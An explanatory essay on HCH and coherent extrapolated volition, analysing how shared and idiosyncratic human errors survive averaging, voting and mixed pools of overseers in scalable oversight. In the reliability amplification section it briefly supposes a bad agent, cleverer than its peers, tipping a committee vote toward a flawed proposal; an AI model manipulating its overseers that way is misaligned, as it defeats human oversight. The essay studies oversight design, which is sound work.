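# Individual and species-wide human error in HCH: what a mixed pool of overseers can correct

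## HCH, extrapolated volition and the kinds of human error

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies in the same way. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in January 2016), Paul Christiano offered it as a definition of what a person would conclude if they could think a matter through far more thoroughly than they can alone. An AI system could then aim at that conclusion instead of the person's first reaction.

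Every copy of Hugh in HCH has his faults, so his prejudices appear throughout the structure. A natural fix is to replace the copies with many different people. This may correct faults that come from Hugh's memories or upbringing, but not faults that all human brains share.

### How HCH works

Christiano's description starts with a man called Hugh and a question-answering machine. Given a question, the machine returns exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had such a machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on, forming a tree of nodes. At each node, one Hugh receives a question, may ask subquestions, and returns an answer to the node above. Hugh is the template human, the one person whose copies fill every node. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of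 problems.

If Hugh passes his question on, every copy does the same and nobody does any work. In the comments under Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver described a strategy that does end, in which Hugh answers what he can directly and splits anything harder into smaller questions.

Take a moral question. A store of toxic waste will begin to leak in about 300 years and, if nobody acts, will give a thousand people a painful illness. How much should the country spend now to prevent it? Hugh, at the top of the tree, cannot settle this in one go, so he puts three questions to three copies of himself:

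- How likely is it that the store will leak and that people will be living nearby?
- How much would it be worth spending to spare a thousand people alive today the same illness?
- How much less, if at all, should a harm count because it lies 300 years off?

The first copy answers one in two, and the second answers $100 million. The third splits his question between two more copies. He asks one whether better medicine will make the illness milder, and that copy says it will probably halve the harm. He asks the other whether the date itself matters, all else being equal. Without consulting anyone, that copy notices that a sufferer three centuries away moves him much less than one next door, and answers that the distant harm should count for a fifth. The third copy multiplies a half by a fifth and reports one tenth. Hugh at the top multiplies $100 million by a half and then by a tenth, and answers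 $5 million.

These figures are illustrative, but they show how much one node can change the answer. If the last copy had said the date makes no difference, the answer would have been $25 million. Hugh at the top never learns about the feeling behind that factor of five. He receives "one tenth", which looks like a considered estimate, from someone he has every reason to find sensible.

A larger HCH tree adds more copies of the same person, Hugh. A commenter asked what HCH could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thought at each node. Christiano guessed that, depending on the human, this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. A tree of that size has about 1.1 billion nodes, which amounts to some three million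 years of Hugh's thought in one-day pieces.

Christiano gave a more formal version of the idea in an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be a function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let R[Q, J] be what a person writes down after working on question Q for a few days, able to ask J any other question they think of. If R[Q, J] = J(Q) for every Q, further reflection changes nothing, and J gives the person's considered judgment. The person has then reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where their judgments and principles fit together and need no more adjusting. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided its answers may be partly random.

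The theorem does not guarantee that the fixed point is unique or good. Christiano's extreme example is a "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. This is also a fixed point, though he thought it unlikely. A more ordinary case matters more for human error. If Hugh always discounts distant suffering, and on reflection sees nothing wrong with doing so, his judgments are consistent even though they include the discount.

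*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay on the human side of alignment research, suggests starting with one person because the problem is already hard in that case, though the group case still matters.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Twelve years before HCH, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a target that includes all of humanity from the start. It starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. For example, Fred might want a diamond and ask for box A when the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this would not help Fred by handing him box A. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

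Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone and to much harder questions. It is what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, divides each person's extrapolation into knowing more facts, considering a wider range of arguments, and having better self-knowledge and somewhat more self-control.

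"Coherent" means that the AI would act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone would presumably object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so it should prevent that. It should leave pizza toppings alone because people would still disagree about them. The strength and clarity of people's wishes count as well as the number who share them. Yudkowsky allowed that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

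Christiano specifies a procedure and hopes that it has good properties, while Yudkowsky specifies the properties and leaves the procedure open. We know who sits at each node in HCH and what passes between them, but not whether the answers would be wise. Christiano worried about this himself. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reply, and adults might be in the child's position relative to something cleverer than they are. Yudkowsky says that his method takes in Fred's brain state and other relevant knowledge, does "something complicated", and produces an account of what Fred would want. He meant even this as an "initial dynamic", a first version good enough to work out what humanity would want in its place.

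This difference is large for a fault like Hugh's discount on distant suffering. If Hugh would drop the discount once he understood where it came from, CEV excludes it by definition, since the extrapolated Hugh does understand, whereas HCH excludes it only if some Hugh in the tree thinks to ask about it and the Hughs above him act on the reply. But nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation. Nobody can run HCH in full either, but Christiano defined approximations in which a prediction algorithm replaces the copies. We can also at least trace the effect of a given mistake at a given node, and what would change if someone else were at that node.

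Under both proposals, whatever corrects human judgment has to come from human minds. Some critics feared that other people are simply rotten. Yudkowsky replied that "rotten" implies a comparison with something nicer, and that the critics' idea of something nicer also came out of a human brain.

### Four layers of error

Mistakes of judgment differ in how many people make them and in whether those people err in the same direction. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein based their book *Noise* (2021) on this distinction. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) explains it with doctors who outline a tumour on a scan. Three doctors share a bias if they all leave out the same edge of the tumour, whereas noise is the scatter of their outlines around the true one. A psychological bias can shift the average judgment away from the truth if most people share it,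 or add to the noise if it differs from person to person. For HCH, it helps to separate four layers.

The shallowest kind of error is occasion noise, the variation in one person's answers to the same question at different times or in different moods. It affects moral judgments too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people on three occasions, six to eight days apart, to judge the same acts in a series of sacrificial dilemmas, where harming one person would save others. Some participants endorsed a judgment on one occasion and not on another. In a blog post about the study, *How Stable Are Moral Judgments* (2022), Sinnott-Armstrong reported that other tests of moral judgment were about as unstable, so the instability probably isn't due only to the dilemmas, which philosophers design to be difficult. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment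 Over Time*, found that people changing their minds in the ordinary sense could not easily explain the shifts. So the Hugh who counts distant harm at a fifth today might well say a quarter next week, without being able to give a reason.

A personal quirk stays with one person from week to week. Perhaps Hugh once saw a public works scheme use up his town's savings, and has rated every long-term project lower since. His neighbour, who made a living from the scheme, doesn't share this habit.

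Cultural habits are harder for people to notice in themselves, because everyone around them has the same habits. Yudkowsky's example is slavery, which seemed normal and harmless to many people who lived with it. He also imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but most of them would recoil at marriages between black and white people, because they still shared that prejudice with their society. In the waste store case, Hugh might come from a society that teaches people to provide only for their own descendants. He would then want to know whether his own family will be living near the leak.

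Personal quirks and cultural habits are both idiosyncratic errors, meaning that people elsewhere do not make them in the same direction. A species-wide bias is an error that nearly all humans make in the same direction. In the waste example, the possible species-wide bias is the sense that pain matters less merely because it is far off in time. How many people have this sense is an empirical question, and people disagree about whether a leaning that everyone shares can be an error.

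Small errors that all go in one direction can distort a group's answer more than large errors that scatter. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* describes a case involving base rates, the background frequencies people should weigh when estimating how likely something is. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking underweighted base rates slightly but consistently. Lower scorers made bigger errors on each problem, but over several problems their average answers seem to have been closer to correct.

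The layers therefore respond differently to a change in who fills the nodes:

| Kind of error | Copies of Hugh | Different people from Hugh's culture | Different people from many cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion noise | Varies, if the copies differ in mood or moment | Varies | Varies |
| Personal quirk | Same in all | Varies | Varies |
| Cultural habit | Same in all | Same in nearly all | Varies |
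| Species-wide bias | Same in all | Same in nearly all | Same in nearly all |

Even the variation among copies in the top row depends on how one sets up the tree. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano holds the person and the surroundings fixed, so that "the same two days" are repeated with only the question and the function J changed. Ten thousand copies who face an identical question would then all give the same answer, including any error caused by a bad mood, so their agreement is very little evidence that the answer is right. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making*, an article on error in the courts, cites a warning from Kahneman and his co-authors that judges who agree may still all be wrong, even though disagreement shows that at least one of them is.

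### The question and four answers to it

A mixed pool is a set of people from different cultures who fill the nodes of HCH in place of copies of one person. How much of the error in HCH would a mixed pool remove, and how much would remain because nearly all humans err in the same way?

Versions of this problem come up in current work on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in such oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight methods may also fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence, and the verdicts of like-minded judges would be correlated.

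Four positions on the remedy are worth keeping apart.

- Mix the pool: people's faults differ enough that independent judgments from varied people will cancel much of the error.
- Expect the worst faults to survive: a committee of humans, however varied, still consists of humans, and a moral blind spot they all share will pass through it untouched.
- Rely on deliberation: enough careful thought can expose even a shared error, so one person's copies might find it without outside help. Christiano's early essay leans this way, since he expected that people who proceed carefully could remove errors from their reasoning faster than they add new ones.
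- Design around the error: UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, starts from the assumption that people are wrong on a small share of questions, without anyone knowing which, and looks for procedures whose answers hold up anyway.

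## What averaging and voting can remove

Hugh, at the top of the HCH tree, can put the same question to a hundred nodes and combine their answers, averaging them if they are numbers and counting votes if the question is yes or no. Both methods are easy to analyse because neither requires anyone to argue or explain. If we ignore how an error at one node affects the nodes above it, we can say fairly exactly which kinds of error each method removes.

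### The parts of a judgment

Take one part of the waste store question: by what percentage should a country discount a harm because it lies 300 years off? Suppose for now that there is a right answer, and call it t. A simple model treats each person's answer x as the truth plus one error from each of the four layers:

x = t + s + c + p + o

Here s is the shared, species-wide bias, c the cultural term, p the personal term and o the occasion noise.

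The terms c, p and o average zero over all cultures, people and occasions because s is defined to include any average error. This means s can include a bias that some cultures lack. If seven cultures in ten push the answer up by 4 points and the other three don't shift it, the average error is 2.8 points, and a pool that draws equally on all ten cultures will keep that error however large it grows.

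The standard measure of error is the squared distance from the truth, (x − t)², which treats a miss of 10 points as a hundred times as bad as a miss of 1. In this model it equals (s + c + p + o)². Multiplying out gives the square of each term, plus cross products such as 2sc and 2po. If c, p and o vary independently of one another, every cross product averages zero. Write C, P and O for the standard deviations of the three varying terms, the usual measure of how widely they spread. The expected squared error of a single answer is then

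s² + C² + P² + O²

Averaging shrinks only the terms that differ between answers. The average of n independent terms has one nth of the variance (the squared standard deviation) of a single term. If Hugh's copies answer over and over, the occasion noise shrinks towards nothing, but s, c and p stay as they were because every copy has them. For endless copies of one randomly chosen person, the expected squared error is s² + C² + P². For n different people, spread evenly over k cultures, it is

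s² + C²/k + (P² + O²)/n

Adding cultures shrinks the C² term and adding people shrinks the P² and O² terms, but the s² term stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the shared bias (s) is 3 points and the standard deviations are 4 points for culture (C), 5 for the person (P) and 6 for the occasion (O).

| Who answers | Calculation | Expected squared error | Typical miss (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
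| One person, once | 9 + 16 + 25 + 36 | 86 | 9.3 |
| Endless copies of one person | 9 + 16 + 25 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 100 people of one culture | 9 + 16 + 61/100 | 25.6 | 5.1 |
| 100 people from ten cultures | 9 + 16/10 + 61/100 | 11.2 | 3.3 |
| Endless people from endless cultures | 9 | 9 | 3.0 |

Averaging endless copies of Hugh removes 36 of the 86 points of expected squared error. Using a hundred of his compatriots instead removes another 24, and spreading the hundred over ten cultures removes most of the 16 that come from culture. The last 9 always remain. In this example, five people from five cultures have an expected squared error of 24.4, while a crowd from a single culture, however large, can never get below 25.

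The figure of 50 for endless copies is an average over everyone who might have been the template human, and a particular Hugh could do much better. If his upbringing and personal history happen to push his answer down by 3 points, they cancel the shared bias exactly, and the average of his copies is correct. If c and p follow bell curves, endless copies of about one person in three would get closer to the truth on this question than a perfectly mixed pool of all humanity. But a different third would probably do better on the next question, and nobody can identify them without already knowing the answer.

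Copying reduces the error to 50 only if the copies differ in mood or in when they answer. If the copies and their surroundings are identical, as in Christiano's early essay, they all return the same answer, and averaging a billion of them leaves the expected squared error at 86, the same as for one copy. To reduce the error, whoever sets up the tree would have to vary something, such as the time of day, the order of the information or the method Hugh uses. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, studied varying the method for a technical task, assessing correlations. They found that averaging could improve accuracy whether the extra assessments came from more experts or from one expert using more methods, with diminishing returns to both.

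How much a mixed pool gains over a hundred compatriots depends heavily on C. If C were 1 instead of 4, the compatriots' expected squared error would be 10.6 and the ten cultures' 9.7, so mixing would gain little. Some evidence suggests that C is small. The psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett used surveys and simulations to compare demographically uniform crowds with diverse ones. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* reports that small crowds could be wiser than individuals, but that it mattered far less whether their members were alike. People from similar backgrounds can think quite differently. However, the diversity studied included gender, race, religion and interests, and distant societies may differ more, especially on moral questions.

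### Why more diversity need not mean less error

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, is known for a formula called the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of numerical answers:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 30 and three people answer 20, 24 and 28. Their average, 24, has a squared error of 36. The individuals' squared errors are 100, 36 and 4, which average 46.7. Their squared distances from 24 are 16, 0 and 16, so the diversity is 10.7. Subtracting the diversity from the average individual error gives the squared error of the group's average: 46.7 − 10.7 = 36.

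The formula holds for any numbers, whether or not people are competent or independent. Since diversity can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the members.

In the worked example, extra diversity reduces the group's error. Each person has an expected squared error of 86 in every row of the table. A hundred compatriots have an expected diversity of 60.4, which leaves a group error of 25.6, while the hundred people from ten cultures have 74.8, which leaves 11.2. The group's error falls by the full increase in diversity because the individuals are just as accurate in both groups. The minus sign doesn't guarantee such a reduction when individual accuracy differs. Even when it is the same, diversity can remove at most 77 of the 86, because everyone shares the remaining 9.

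In general, though, changing the members alters both terms on the right. Suppose the answers change from 20, 24 and 28 to 12, 24 and 36. Diversity rises from 10.7 to 96, but the individuals' average squared error rises from 46.7 to 132, so the group's error is still 36. Other newcomers could increase it. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* makes the same objection, that the theorem is an identity and doesn't by itself show whether a more diverse group will be more accurate. A mixed pool helps in our example because we assumed that people from other cultures judge as well as Hugh's compatriots do and make different mistakes.

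In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) tested whether diversity and accuracy were linked in real guesses. They asked students at the University of São Paulo to estimate the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. They then drew thousands of random groups from these guesses and compared each group's diversity with its error. For the jar, the correlation was between −0.005 and 0.07, depending on group size, so diversity was almost no help in predicting accuracy. The test is fairly narrow, since all the groups came from the same science and engineering students and differed in diversity only by chance. It doesn't show what would happen if people who think differently joined.

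The same experiments are more informative about shared bias:

| Task | Truth | Average guess | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% |
| Sweets in a jar | 636 | 531 | 16.5% |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 561 | 28.4% |

For the paper strip, larger groups were more likely to come within 5% of the truth. For the jar, groups of five did best, with a 14% chance of coming that close, and the average of 20 or more students was less likely to do so than a single guess picked at random. The averages of larger groups clustered more tightly around 531, which is wrong, whereas a single guess could land near the truth by luck. Averaging still reduced the squared error a great deal. Based on the published spread of the guesses, the typical student was off by about 245 sweets, while the average of all 105 students was off by 105 sweets. Nobre and Fontanari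 suspect that crowds owe some of their reputation to people selectively retelling the successes. In the best-known success, Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average guess of an ox's weight by visitors to a livestock show was within 1% of the truth.

Whether averaging helps can depend on how the penalty for an error grows with its size. As *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains, the average beats a randomly chosen answer on any strictly convex measure of error, which roughly means one where each further step away from the truth adds a larger penalty than the last. Squared error is such a measure, but not every real penalty is. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of a professor who tells a class that they have all missed the answer in the same direction, and who will deduct the square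 root of each student's error from their grade. If two students are off by 1 and 9, they lose 1 and 3 marks, or 2 on average. If they both hand in the average of their answers, each is off by 5 and loses 2.24 marks.

Suppose the waste store leaks just as badly when partly sealed as when unsealed, and people everywhere tend to underestimate the cost of sealing it. A budget based on the average estimate will then almost certainly be too small to prevent the leak, while one based on a randomly chosen person's estimate might be large enough. The case for averaging is therefore weaker when the shared bias is large and falling just short is worth little, though nobody would recommend choosing budgets at random.

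### How many independent minds a crowd is worth

The cultural term in the model is one source of correlated errors: if one of Hugh's compatriots discounts the future too heavily, the others probably do too. Page's slides include a formula that covers correlation from any source. The expected squared error of an average of n people is

B² + V/n + ((n − 1)/n) × K

where B is their average bias, V is the average variance of their individual errors and K is the average covariance, which measures how far pairs of errors move together. As n grows, V/n disappears, but B² and K remain. For the hundred compatriots in the example, B is 3, V is 77 and K is 16, and the formula gives 25.6 as before.

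Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would be as informative as a given set of dependent ones. Set bias aside and suppose that every pair of people has errors with the same correlation, r. Then K = rV, and the variance of the average is V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent people has variance V/m. The two are equal when

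m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. This number approaches 1/r as the group grows, so it never exceeds five. Clemen and Winkler called such limits "remarkably low".

This explains why a few foreigners did so well in the worked example. Setting aside the shared bias, the errors of two people from the same culture have a correlation of 16/77, or about 0.21, so averaging any number of them reduces error no more than averaging about 4.8 people from different cultures would. Copies of Hugh also share his personal term, which raises the correlation to 41/77, or about 0.53, so even an unlimited number of them reduces error less than two people from different cultures would.

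Correlations among real experts can be higher still. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In a study at *Time* magazine, 13 managers and sales staff forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell, and their average correlation was 0.60. At that level, 13 people are worth about 1.6 independent ones. Some of this agreement may come from experts being right rather than sharing errors, so the formula may understate their value. In Broomell and Budescu's model of how agreement arises, each expert weighs the same set of clues and adds random noise. Two experts' judgments correlate more strongly if the clues overlap or the experts give them similar weights, and less strongly if the experts are unreliable.

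Low correlation is therefore not always a good sign, because people who answer carelessly won't agree with each other either. Broomell and Budescu cite a related result about judges who estimate probabilities. As the number of judges grows, their average points more and more clearly to the right answer if their estimates are independent given the truth, but not if they all hold the same underlying belief and differ only in random noise, as Hugh's copies would.

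A correlation can also fail to reveal a shared bias. It measures whether people's errors rise and fall together around their own averages, so an error of exactly 3 points in everybody, on every question, doesn't affect it. Broomell and Budescu's model assumes that judges are unbiased, and so does the formula for m. A pool could have a measured correlation of zero and still always be 3 points off. A shared error that was large on some questions and small on others would show up as correlation, but only to someone who knew the right answers and could calculate the errors.

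These results suggest how to choose a pool's members to reduce the errors that pooling can remove. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* divides forecasters into types whose members tend to err together. In a small group, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large group, the type whose members have the least covariance with one another should dominate, even if they are individually less accurate. Suppose that Hugh's compatriots have a cultural variance of 16 and individual variances totalling 61, as before, while a more argumentative society has a cultural variance of 4 and individual variances totalling 100. One person from Hugh's society is the better judge, with an expected squared error of 86 against 113. But for groups of a hundred, the expected squared errors are 25.6 for Hugh's society and 14 for the argumentative one, which has the lower error in any group of four or more.

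Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, also allowed for biased forecasters and found that accuracy and diversity trade off linearly in large groups. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* provides experimental support for accepting weaker judges in exchange for different errors. Some people judged intuitively and others analytically. Errors were less correlated between the two kinds of judge than within either kind, and mixed crowds did better than uniform ones. In one of the three studies, this held even though the intuitive judgments were less accurate. HCH trees can be enormous, which puts them in the range where differences between people's errors matter more than individual skill.

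### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

Many questions in an HCH tree have only two possible answers, such as whether the date of a harm matters in itself. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result about votes on such questions in 1785. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently, then a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach a correct majority. The probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

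With p = 0.6, three voters are all right with probability 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98% of the time. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives a more extreme case. If 100,000 people are each right only 51% of the time, the probability of a correct majority is about 0.99999999987. The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the right answer, and over enough tosses the right answer almost always comes up more often than the wrong one.

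If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be correct. Voters who are right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35% of the time in groups of three, and about 2% in groups of 101. In a large vote, the answer voters lean towards is nearly certain to win, whether or not it is true.

When people choose among more than two answers and the most popular one wins, p need not exceed one half. A large group will find the right answer as long as each voter is more likely to pick it than any particular wrong one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. A shared bias can make the vote fail by drawing people to the same wrong answer. If 40% choose the right answer and the rest split evenly among three wrong ones, the right answer wins, but it loses if 45% choose the same wrong answer.

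Voting ignores how far each estimate is from the dividing line, so a vote can become less accurate even as the average estimate becomes more accurate. *The Crowd Classification Problem* found that this can happen when people exchange numerical estimates before voting. For example, suppose the right amount to spend on the waste store is $60 million, and five people must vote on whether it is more than $50 million. Their private estimates, in millions, are 60, 52, 52, 20 and 20, so they correctly vote yes by three to two. They then compare estimates, and everyone except the most accurate person moves halfway towards the average of 40.8. The new average is 42.7, which is slightly closer to the right amount, but the vote is now four to one for no.

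### Common causes and hard questions

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large electorate is practically infallible on any question where its members are slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this conclusion is absurd, and they blame the theorem's assumption that votes are independent. Votes can be correlated even when voters have no contact with each other, if something else influences them all. Secret ballots, which people often cite to defend the assumption, therefore prevent copying but don't guarantee independence.

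Their example is a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The economists never speak to one another, but they all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake. They may also rely on the same mistaken theory. Even bad weather could cause a shared error, if it gives all of them headaches. Asking more economists doesn't remove these errors, because the new ones will have seen the same figures and learned the same theory.

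A species-wide bias fits this description too. The common cause is the human brain, and every possible member of the panel has one.

The problem also affects panels of AI models that grade other models' work. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that if hidden factors influence several AI judges at once, methods that assume the judges err independently remain worse than the best possible method, no matter how many judges are added. In small panels, such methods can even choose the opposite of the verdict that the votes best support.

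Dietrich and Spiekermann solve this by holding the common causes fixed, so that we consider only cases where the economists have these figures, this theory and this weather. Whatever still differs between them is private to each, so their votes are now independent. But this makes the other assumption, competence, harder to meet. Economists may be right more often than not over all the questions they face, but when the evidence on a particular question is misleading, most of them will be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence, because the more circumstances we hold fixed to secure independence, the more likely we are to find cases in which people do worse than chance.

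The theorem's conclusion can fail even when people are right more than half the time on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann constructed a case in which half of all questions are easy, and each economist gets them right 99% of the time. The other half are slightly misleading, and each economist gets them right 49% of the time. One economist gets 74% of all questions right. A majority vote among a very large number of economists gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, for a total of about 50%.

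They therefore replaced Condorcet's condition with a different one. Questions that people get right 70% of the time must be at least as common as questions they get right 30% of the time, and the same must hold for every other pair of accuracies equally far above and below 50%. The example with 99% and 49% fails this test because there are no questions at 51% to balance those at 49%. When the condition holds, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, as Condorcet said, but their accuracy approaches a different limit from his 100%. The new limit is the share of questions on which people do better than chance, plus half the share on which they do exactly as well as chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem.

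Suppose each person is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%. One person's overall score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. Majorities do better overall, but only on the easier questions:

| Number of voters | Right on the easier four fifths | Right on the harder fifth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 67% |
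| 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | About 80% |

A huge committee's 80% accuracy is a large improvement on one person's 62%. But on the harder fifth of questions, one person has a fair chance of being right and the committee has almost none. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell which questions these are, because about 70% of a large committee backs the right answer on an easier question and about the same share backs the wrong answer on a harder one.

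A small committee can beat a large one if the harder questions are only mildly misleading and the easier ones are very easy. *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), a blog post, quotes research by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, who argue that real committees often face such a mixture, with mostly easy tasks and a few surprisingly difficult ones. If each person is right 95% of the time on four fifths of questions and 40% of the time on the rest, one person gets 84% right overall, a majority vote of three gets about 86%, and a majority vote of a very large group gets only 80%. The first few extra voters fix most of the slips on easy questions, while further voters mainly make a wrong answer more likely on the hard ones.

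A mixed pool can change which questions count as difficult. A question may mislead only people from one culture, because of something they all learned as children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a large group doesn't need every member to be competent, as long as the members' average chance of being right stays above one half. Suppose a pool is drawn equally from ten cultures, and people are right with probability 0.3 if their culture has a particular blind spot and 0.7 if it doesn't. If one culture has the blind spot, the average is 0.66 and a large vote will almost certainly be right, whereas a large vote within that culture would almost certainly be wrong. The mixed vote still works when four cultures have the blind spot. With five, it is equally likely to be right or wrong, and with six or more, each additional voter makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

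## The case for a mixed pool of overseers

Many of the errors that could occur in a tree made up entirely of copies of Hugh would occur only because every node is the same person. He has his own politics, grew up in one town, never studied geology and has a weakness for certain kinds of argument. Most people don't share these faults, so filling the nodes with many different people might remove a lot of error at once.

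If Hugh believes that governments squander most of what they spend, he will lower his estimate of the benefit of sealing the waste store. So will the copy he asks to check his reasoning, and any further copies consulted by that copy. Each finds the others' answers sensible, and the tree returns what looks like a consensus among a thousand careful people. The norms of Hugh's town, such as providing only for one's own descendants, have the same effect.

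Copying Hugh doesn't fill gaps in his knowledge either. Suppose the store has a clay lining, and only one person in a thousand knows that such a lining can crack as it dries. If Hugh doesn't know this, neither do his copies, and each has only a short time to find out. A tree of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a 63% chance of including someone who knows, and a tree of 5,000 has a 99% chance, though that person still has to receive the right question.

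A big tree also selects for persuasive answers, because the person at each node passes up whatever convinced them. Suppose one copy of Hugh, far down the tree, comes up with a wrong argument that happens to appeal to him. Every Hugh above finds it just as appealing, so it reaches the top. Christiano's "virus" is the extreme case. In a mixed tree, the argument has to convince a different person at every level. If it works on one person in five, it will convince ten people in a row about once in ten million attempts. An argument that works on 95% of people will convince all ten 60% of the time, so a mixed tree is much better at stopping arguments that appeal to Hugh's type than ones that appeal to nearly everyone. It also stops some good arguments. A sound but difficult proof that four people in five accept would reach the top only 11% of the time.

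### Reliability amplification

In October 2016, Christiano described a procedure he called reliability amplification, which combines several unreliable agents into a more reliable one. He had AI systems in mind, but the procedure would work the same way for people.

Error correction is needed whenever a decision depends on many agents. If a decision draws on ten agents, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad agent is enough to ruin the result, the decision will go wrong nearly 10% of the time. If larger decisions each draw on ten of these decisions, and so on up the levels, the failure rate soon approaches 100%. An HCH tree has many such levels.

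Christiano's procedure for a single decision has four steps:

1. Draw three agents at random from the pool.
2. Let them discuss the question, and have each propose an answer.
3. Ask each agent which of the three proposals it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Let e be the probability that an agent is bad. If e is 1%, all three agents are good 97% of the time, and the group should then do well. Two or more are bad about 0.03% of the time, and the group then fails. This probability is roughly 3e², so it shrinks quickly as e falls.

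How much the procedure helps depends on the remaining 2.9% of cases, which have one bad agent and two good ones. If the group chooses blindly, the bad proposal wins a third of the time and the overall failure rate is still 1%. In the best case, the good agents always recognise each other's proposals as good and outvote the bad one, and the failure rate falls to 0.03%, a drop from e to about e². If the bad proposal still wins one time in ten, the failure rate is about 0.3%. Christiano thought a more modest improvement like this was more likely, and hoped that repeating the procedure would add up to a large one.

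All this depends on agents failing independently. Three identical copies of Hugh are either all good or all bad, so a committee of them fails as often as he does. A mixed pool supplies that independence. Christiano's model also treats an agent as either good on every question or bad in general, which leaves out questions that most agents get wrong.

The good agents must also be able to agree on one answer. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks one of the hundred at random. If agents with different good answers can't settle on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and the failure rate stays at 1%. A mixed pool is at a disadvantage here, because copies of Hugh would probably have similar ideas about which good answer to choose.

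Agreement is harder still when a task takes several steps. Three agents might each have a sensible plan, but if the group takes the first step of one plan, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue. The other two can't check or replace that agent later unless all three have worked out a common plan, and the discussion this requires leaves less time to think about the question. The agents also need to be about equally able. A bad agent much cleverer than the others might fail to win with its own proposal, but could still tip the vote towards an honest proposal with a flaw the others couldn't see.

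### Three places to put different people

There are at least three ways to bring different people into an HCH tree:

- **Mixed nodes:** one randomly chosen person answers at each node, without any voting.
- **Panels:** several people answer separately at each node, and the majority answer goes up the tree.
- **Parallel trees:** each person gets a whole tree filled with their own copies, and the trees vote on the final answer.

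Suppose that one person in 100 has a fault that ruins any tree they enter, and that a tree has 1,000 nodes. With a single template, the tree fails only if that template has the fault, which is 1% of the time. With mixed nodes, the tree succeeds only if all 1,000 people are free of the fault. The probability of this is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so the tree fails about 99.996% of the time.

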